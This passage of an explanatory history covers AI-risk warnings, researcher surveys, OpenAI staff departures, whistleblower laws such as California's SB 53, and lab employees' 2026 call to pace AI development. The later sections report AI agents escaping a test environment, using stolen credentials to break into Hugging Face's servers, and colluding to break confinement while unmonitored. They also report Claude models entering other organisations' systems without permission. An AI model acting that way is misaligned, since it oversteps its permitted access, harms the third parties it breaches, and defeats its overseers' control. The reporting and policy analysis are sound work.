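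But the leading companies did not act as though they had raised the alarm to obtain burdensome rules for everyone. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train, far above what a small competitor could spend. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies seem to have preferred the idea of a regulator to any particular regulation, which fits a milder form of self-interest. And many of the signatories, including Bengio and Russell, were academics with no model to sell.

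### What governments gave

Governments responded faster than they had to any earlier warning from AI's builders, going back to Norbert Wiener's. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies promised to test models before releasing them, guard them against theft and work on ways to mark AI-generated content. They set no deadlines and faced no specific penalty for failing.

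President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to inform the government and hand over the results of safety tests. No known model had needed that many operations at the time. The order gave officials no new power to stop the training or release of a model. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

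Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. Bengio went on to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. Britain and the United States each set up a safety institute to test new models, but the institutes depended largely on companies agreeing to provide the models. In 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" in its institute's name with "Security", and the American government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

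The European Union went furthest, with an AI Act that since August 2025 has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The warnings of 2023 were only partly responsible, because the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

The pause letter had asked for a halt, enforced by outside auditors and governments. Its supporters instead got research institutes, reports and some testing, so governments acknowledged the warning without acting on it. Governments did more in response to the one-sentence statement, but it's hard to say whether they acted on that either, because a government can call something a global priority by holding a summit. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts how likely it was that the United States, Britain or the European Union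 would restrict the first public release of any AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median answer was 50%.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the number of signatories soon passed 100,000. The heads of the leading labs had signed the sentence about extinction but did not sign this statement. The ban would last until both conditions were met, which avoided the problem of what would happen after six months. The statement did not explain who would judge whether the conditions had been met, or how anyone would catch a company that cheated.

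*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published the following month, argued that a halt would need every relevant company and government to take part. No government adopted the ban. In the summer of 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for the tools to slow AI development.

### What researchers thought, before and after

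Some experts had been worried about AI for fifty years when Hinton resigned, though journalists often treated his resignation as news that an expert had become worried. In 1973, Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

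In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked a mixed group of experts how high-level machine intelligence would turn out, and they published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Oren Etzioni, in a 2016 poll, asked only when superintelligence would come. The longest series of comparable answers is from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey that University College London ran in 2024 with different questions.

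| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | About a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Median 5% for "extremely bad" |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | Median 5% for "extremely bad" |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5% for "extremely bad" |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | 4% | 3% named existential risk as their main worry |

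Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, complained in *Scientific American* that the AI Impacts surveys asked leading questions. Critics have also said that the surveys attracted people who already feared AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that a few people who already feared AI produced the result, but the 85% who never replied might still have answered differently.

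Another reason the figures are imprecise is that answers varied with the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Others were asked for the probability that the same disaster would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so the disaster can't be more likely to happen that way than by any route. Mentioning a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. A researcher who writes "5%" probably means that the disaster is unlikely but shouldn't be dismissed.

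Read that way, the 5% and University College London's 3% are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the same respondents expected more benefits than risks from AI, while 9% expected more risks than benefits.

The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 provide a rough test of whether the warnings of 2023 changed researchers' minds, because the first came before ChatGPT and the second in October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction. The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, did not change. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, according to a comment on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a page where people bet on the next survey. The share who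 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They also found that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

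The warnings of 2023 persuaded few researchers of anything new. They may still have made it easier to say in public what many researchers already thought in private, which was the aim of the one-sentence statement. The Pew Research Center did find that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. But millions of people also first used a chatbot in those months, and nobody can separate the effect of Hinton's interviews from the effect of ChatGPT.

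Researchers have become more worried since. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cited, the share who gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance had risen above half. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, consulted in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower bar than extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. By then their views were closer to those of the American public, 64% of whom thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most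 adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The open letters were probably not the main cause of this later change, since researchers' answers had barely moved in the months when the letters were in the news. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Good had described that danger in 1965, but these researchers could watch AI systems begin to do parts of their jobs.

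## OpenAI's departures and the laws on whistleblowers, 2024–2026

In July 2023, within about two months of Sam Altman signing the statement on extinction, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, led the team with Jan Leike. By the end of May 2024, both had resigned and the team no longer existed.

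### The missing computing power

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on old hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, for example, the pledge could have meant 20,000 chips for all four years, or 5,000 a year. It could also have meant 1,000 or 2,000 for three years and most of the share in the fourth, in which case OpenAI would not yet have been behind in May 2024. Under any of these interpretations, however, the team could not receive its share after OpenAI had disbanded it.

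The shortage may have been connected to the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire him, then said he regretted it after the staff rebelled. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's problems then got worse because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

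Sutskever left politely in mid-May, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike was blunter, writing on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups.

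Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put more weight on testing models already in development than on theories about controlling future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in placing safety researchers inside the wider research group, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people training a model can probably find its faults sooner. But this doesn't address Leike's complaint that safety researchers didn't have enough chips. More of them left over the summer, and by August Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including another founder, John Schulman.

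### Shares in exchange for silence

Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April. OpenAI had hired him in 2022 to forecast AI progress, and he came to believe there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, far above the median in any large survey of researchers. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more of its time and resources guarding against the risks. According to a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald, Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed.

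OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, in an article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, reported that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he valued his shares at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned.

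OpenAI gave in within a week of Piper's first report. On 18 May Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and said he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published leaked documents that, according to Gizmodo, showed he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. He may have signed them without reading them, so this proves only that he had the chance to know. He and two colleagues also answered questions at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

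On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. A forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal court to hear their view that OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, Fortune (2025) reported. Under the old terms, a former employee who did that could have lost their vested shares.

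### The four requests

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The dangers they named ran from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. They argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and knew things about their systems that they had hardly any duty to share. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

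- to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by withholding money they have already earned
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

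The last request would have harmed the companies most, because it might have put their secrets in the newspapers. The signatories softened it by accepting that employees should first use a proper anonymous channel, once one existed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, but the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

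### Dangers that break no law

The letter also pointed out a gap in the law. California already protected employees who reported a breach of any law to a government agency or a manager, as the legal think tank LawAI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, but training a dangerous model was not illegal.

Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft disputed this when his account was published. Even if Kokotajlo was right, the companies had broken their own procedure but not clearly any law, so an employee who reported the test to the government could not have counted on whistleblower protection.

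SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, would have narrowed this gap. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote it to require outside audits and protect employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, though he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", according to a California Legislature analysis. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which also recommended protecting contractors as well as employees.

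### What SB 53 protects

Newsom signed Senator Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Those earning over $500 million a year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The law gives the most protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The text published by FindLaw defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control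 of its developer or user.

| | What they may report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered employee | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
| Any other employee | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
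| Contractor | Nothing, unless a court treats them as an employee | – |

Ana, a hypothetical employee of a large AI company in California, tests whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. She finds that a new model gives expert instructions, unavailable elsewhere, for spreading a deadly virus, and that its safeguards often fail. Her managers decide to release it anyway. She writes to the attorney general, and the company fires her. The law protects Ana because her job is to assess such risks and she had reasonable cause to believe the danger was real. It applies even if nobody has been hurt and the release is legal.

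Ben writes the same company's billing software. He sees Ana's results on an internal message board, sends the attorney general the same warning, and loses his job too. The law does not protect Ben, because he has no responsibility for safety and reported a danger rather than a violation of the law. He would have a case if the company had promised in its published plan to hold back any model that failed Ana's test, because breaking that promise would violate SB 53. If Ana had gone to a newspaper, the law would not clearly have protected her either.

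In court, Ana would need only show that her report had probably contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. Motives are hard for outsiders to judge. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product launch and gave an unrelated reason, which she denied. Large companies must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly and report to directors every quarter, according to the whistleblower section on FindLaw. But the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, so the employee's own lawsuit is a greater risk to a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

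### The late amendments

Earlier drafts had covered contractors, board members and every employee. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators narrowed the definition between 2 and 5 September 2025. Senator Wiener told the newspaper he couldn't recall the details, and his office would not say who had taken part. His staff said he had held talks with TechNet, an industry group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The same round of bargaining removed outside audits and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. At least one change made the bill stricter, lowering the threshold from the 100 deaths given in a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version.

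Some early supporters were dismayed. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, said the narrower definition threatened accountability. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press called it unprecedented. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage.

The Public Press itself seems to have misread the law when it reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, employees have protection only once harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" do require some actual harm, but that list defines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Rosenberg's complaint is also overstated, because the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. LawAI's more careful version is that few people can estimate how many deaths a new technology might cause, so an employee who isn't sure the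 figure exceeds 50 may keep quiet. LawAI also points out that New York's existing law protects warnings of significant harm to even one person.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these protections, more would abuse them, and that companies had reason to worry about trade secrets. His argument would be strong against letting employees go to the press, but it is weaker against SB 53, which lets them take their concerns only to officials and certain people inside the company. Airlines, railways and car makers also have secrets, and the Public Press found that federal law protects both employees and contractors in those industries. Senator Wiener could fairly answer that SB 1047 had offered broader protection and never became law.

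### Washington and Brussels

New York and Illinois have since passed similar frontier AI laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about risks before deciding on stricter rules. Insiders would be a good source of such evidence, which is a reason to protect more of them.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had written to Altman in 2024 about OpenAI's agreements, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with senators from both parties. It would protect private employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, and the danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay. In June 2026, *S. 1792* listed no action since the bill went to committee thirteen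 months earlier.

That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, and in late August they were still urging Congress to pass it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warned that the original bill could fail to cover employees who report breaches of state AI laws and outside evaluators whom companies hire to test their models. Those state laws are in doubt. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his attorney general to challenge them in court, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan in the House of Representatives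 to override them for three years.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists whistleblower protection among the subjects covered by both the American state laws and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive, which still protects people for reporting breaches of the law. But the Act also requires companies to reduce serious risks, so a European employee who sees a company neglect such a risk can often point to a breach. The directive also protects contractors and whistleblowers' relatives, and in some cases people who go public, for example when danger is imminent.

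### Why the request about procedure did better

The signatories got some of what they asked for. OpenAI met most of the first request itself. California granted part of the second, but only as an internal channel for some employees, and LawAI expects that companies could often work out who had used it. Nobody granted the fourth. SB 53 doesn't address threats to take back shares, so an employee threatened as Kokotajlo was would have to persuade a court that the threat counted as retaliation. The complaint about priorities achieved less than these requests did. OpenAI set up a new safety committee as it began training its next flagship model, but it never restored the Superalignment team or the share of chips it had promised the team. According to Tech Brew, Altman was saying by 2026 that his outlook did not fit much of traditional AI safety.

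Much of the difference comes from how much OpenAI had to give up in each case. OpenAI said it had never used the clause about shares, so it lost almost nothing by removing it. Giving a fifth of its chips to safety research would have weakened or delayed its products while it competed with companies that had made no such promise.

Employees' shares also gave them opposite incentives on the two questions. Anyone who owned shares could lose them under the exit agreement, including people who thought talk of extinction was nonsense. But shareholders also had a reason to want successful products, so supporting what Leike asked for might have made them poorer. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that when the board fired Altman, the vast majority of staff threatened to quit unless he came back, and that most preferred working at a more conventional start-up.

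The two complaints also needed different evidence. Once reporters had the exit papers, OpenAI could hardly deny what was in them. Whether the company spent too little on safety was a matter of judgement, and Altman and Brockman could answer that they preferred a different kind of safety research. Legislators didn't have to settle that dispute to agree that employees should be free to speak. More than 20 groups backed Senator Grassley's bill, according to his office. They included consumer, labour and anti-fraud organisations with no shared view about superintelligence.

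The signatories wanted these protections so that employees could help hold the companies to account, but that also requires someone with the power to act on employees' reports. LawAI found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its plans. In the example above, Ana could win back her job or collect damages, but the company could still release the model.

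## Lab employees ask for a way to slow down, July–December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, models that take many actions on their own to complete a task, had escaped from a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and get information they needed for their task. Anthropic later reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

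Earlier warnings about loss of control had mostly concerned machines that nobody had built. These incidents were tiny compared with what I. J. Good had feared, and the companies could still halt their tests. But the models had entered real organisations' computers without being told to.

### The emails about testing

Two OpenAI employees had emailed warnings to top executives months earlier, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report of 29 September. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, either for capabilities or for security. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards.

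The employees were asking for something modest that would have delayed OpenAI. Better monitoring might not have kept the agents inside the test, but it could have helped somebody notice sooner. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah say in their opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI failed to monitor the agents' reasoning even after catching them breaking confinement to work together. All three support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but their charge is specific enough for OpenAI to refute if it is wrong.

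OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company took every safety concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said the company recognised it needed to move faster and had slowed some of its AI development, according to a Chinese account of the Times report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). In this reply, he did not dispute that executives had put the release date first.

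Outsiders who reported weaknesses had a similar experience. In July researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had used a rival's model to find a way into OpenAI's systems. The flaw could have let them read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote back that it was pathetic to go to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

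AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. They told OpenAI's leaders and board that foreign governments could get hold of its technology fairly easily, partly because anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate places with strict access controls. In October federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

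By then the company had started to act. In August an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Staff had complained for years, but the move came about a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that it took the incident to persuade managers.

OpenAI went further in late September, when it paused training of its most advanced models and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) adds that OpenAI considered the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. The sacrifice was smaller than it may appear, because customers don't want a model that ignores instructions either. The day after the cancellation, OpenAI launched a cheaper model instead.

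### What the statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of several frontier labs published on 28 July, is about the automation of AI research and doesn't mention the break-ins. The leading companies believed they might be close to automating it, and the signatories saw a real risk that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control. Society might need to slow AI development, but each company and country was under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone together.

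The signatories therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Unlike the open letter of March 2023, the statement did not ask for a pause. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down in case the technology outpaced the people building it.

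*Pacing the Frontier* mentions "technical and governance tools" but doesn't list any. To see what they might be, suppose the United States and China agreed that no lab would use more than 10,000 chips to run AI systems that do AI research. Inspectors would need ways to count each lab's chips, to find data centres the lab had not declared, and to tell research from ordinary work for customers, though the calculations may look the same. Engineers can work on these, but governments would have to decide when the limit began and ended and what to do about a lab that broke it.

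The statement had 1,134 signatories on the day it was published. Its website later listed 1,171, and Fortune reported more than 1,300 in September. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. It also credits its co-author Jasmine Wang with coining the term "pacing".

### When the people in charge sign

Many of the signers ran the labs or their research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, Jared Kaplan and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement. Google's staff had asked their managers to give up Project Maven in 2018, whereas the 2026 statement was a request to the government that managers and staff signed together.

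Amodei signed the statement even though he could have slowed Anthropic himself. The statement's explanation is competition between labs. If four labs are level and one stops for three months, the other three carry on, so the most capable AI advances just as far and the lab that stopped falls three months behind. A chief executive who believes this can sincerely ask for a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone.

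The argument is sound if rivals would carry on, but any lab can use it, including one that does not want to slow down. One way to tell whether a lab wants to slow down is to see whether it takes useful steps that would not put it behind. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, suggested such a step in a comment beneath his signature. He wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

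*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the following weeks OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, partly in response to the statement, while they investigated what their models had done. But both were also reportedly working on more powerful models. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training one significantly more capable than Astra, its best released model.

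In the leaked prospectus for its stock listing, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company has to disclose risks in its prospectus, partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so a warning there is weaker evidence of conviction than one that harms its author's interests. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

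Official endorsement made signing safer for junior employees, so many more people could do it. But when a chief executive welcomes the signatures, outsiders can infer less from them about how strongly the signers feel. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked most of his wealth in 2024 for the freedom to criticise OpenAI.

The statement's wording also suited signers with a wide range of opinions. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. Other signers may have wanted a way to slow down only as a precaution. Because the statement doesn't say when to slow down, these disagreements would emerge only if the tools to do so existed.

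### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon found the labs' position much less defensible. He was 27 and had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Announcing his resignation on 7 September, he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully understood the stakes. Anthropic's staff did understand them, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any rival to be as responsible.

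Coxon criticized Anthropic, whereas most earlier public resignations had been aimed at OpenAI. His criticism was also harder to answer with another safety team or statement of concern, because he accepted that people at Anthropic already understood the danger.

Two senior Anthropic researchers agreed with part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing models, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they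 are".

Hubinger and Marks confirmed the danger, and Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, also confirmed the reasons for the race. Neither had to accept Coxon's conclusion that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, because someone who thinks a worse company would otherwise win the race can agree with nearly every fact in Coxon's announcement and still work at Anthropic.

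Executives at both companies argued that safety and capability need not conflict. They said more powerful models seemed to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the consequences could be worse when they didn't. A model that misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time will do 50% more damage overall.

Coxon's post also encouraged OpenAI employees to speak. Mikita Balesni wrote on 10 September that he too thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

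### Antitrust law

Labs that want to slow down together face a legal problem, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If three chatbot companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months, subscribers would pay the same price for older products, and no company would lose customers to the other two. The companies would say they were acting for safety, but their agreement would work much like an ordinary cartel.

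Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers treated the company leaders' public support for slowing AI as evidence of an illegal agreement.

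The companies have an obvious defence, since several chief executives can favour a slowdown without having agreed on one, and OpenAI had begun training a more powerful model three weeks earlier. But even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers nervous about meetings between rivals. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for labs to compare safety tests, but it would protect them less if they agreed to delay products.

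### The White House accord

President Donald Trump had no interest in a slowdown. On the morning of 29 September he promised not to "stifle" AI, which he expected to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Later that day he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" was the name he had just ordered federal agencies to use for AI. The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The other four companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

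Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- Its own controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
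- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers roughly what the two OpenAI employees had asked for in their emails. If OpenAI had followed it a few months earlier, its executives could hardly have answered that the tests had to be done quickly. But the accord created no legal requirement, so the same executives would still decide whether a test could wait. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

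*Pacing the Frontier* had requested an international effort to make slowing down possible, and the accord did not provide one. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text included a statement that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. In the terms used for earlier cases, Washington absorbed the warning, taking up the concern about unsafe models but leaving out the request for pacing.

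### Three dismissals

On 1 October, two days after Brockman signed, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang managed a safety programme.

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement. In it, the company said that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and that they had broken the trust the work required. OpenAI later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations, but did not say what the violations were.

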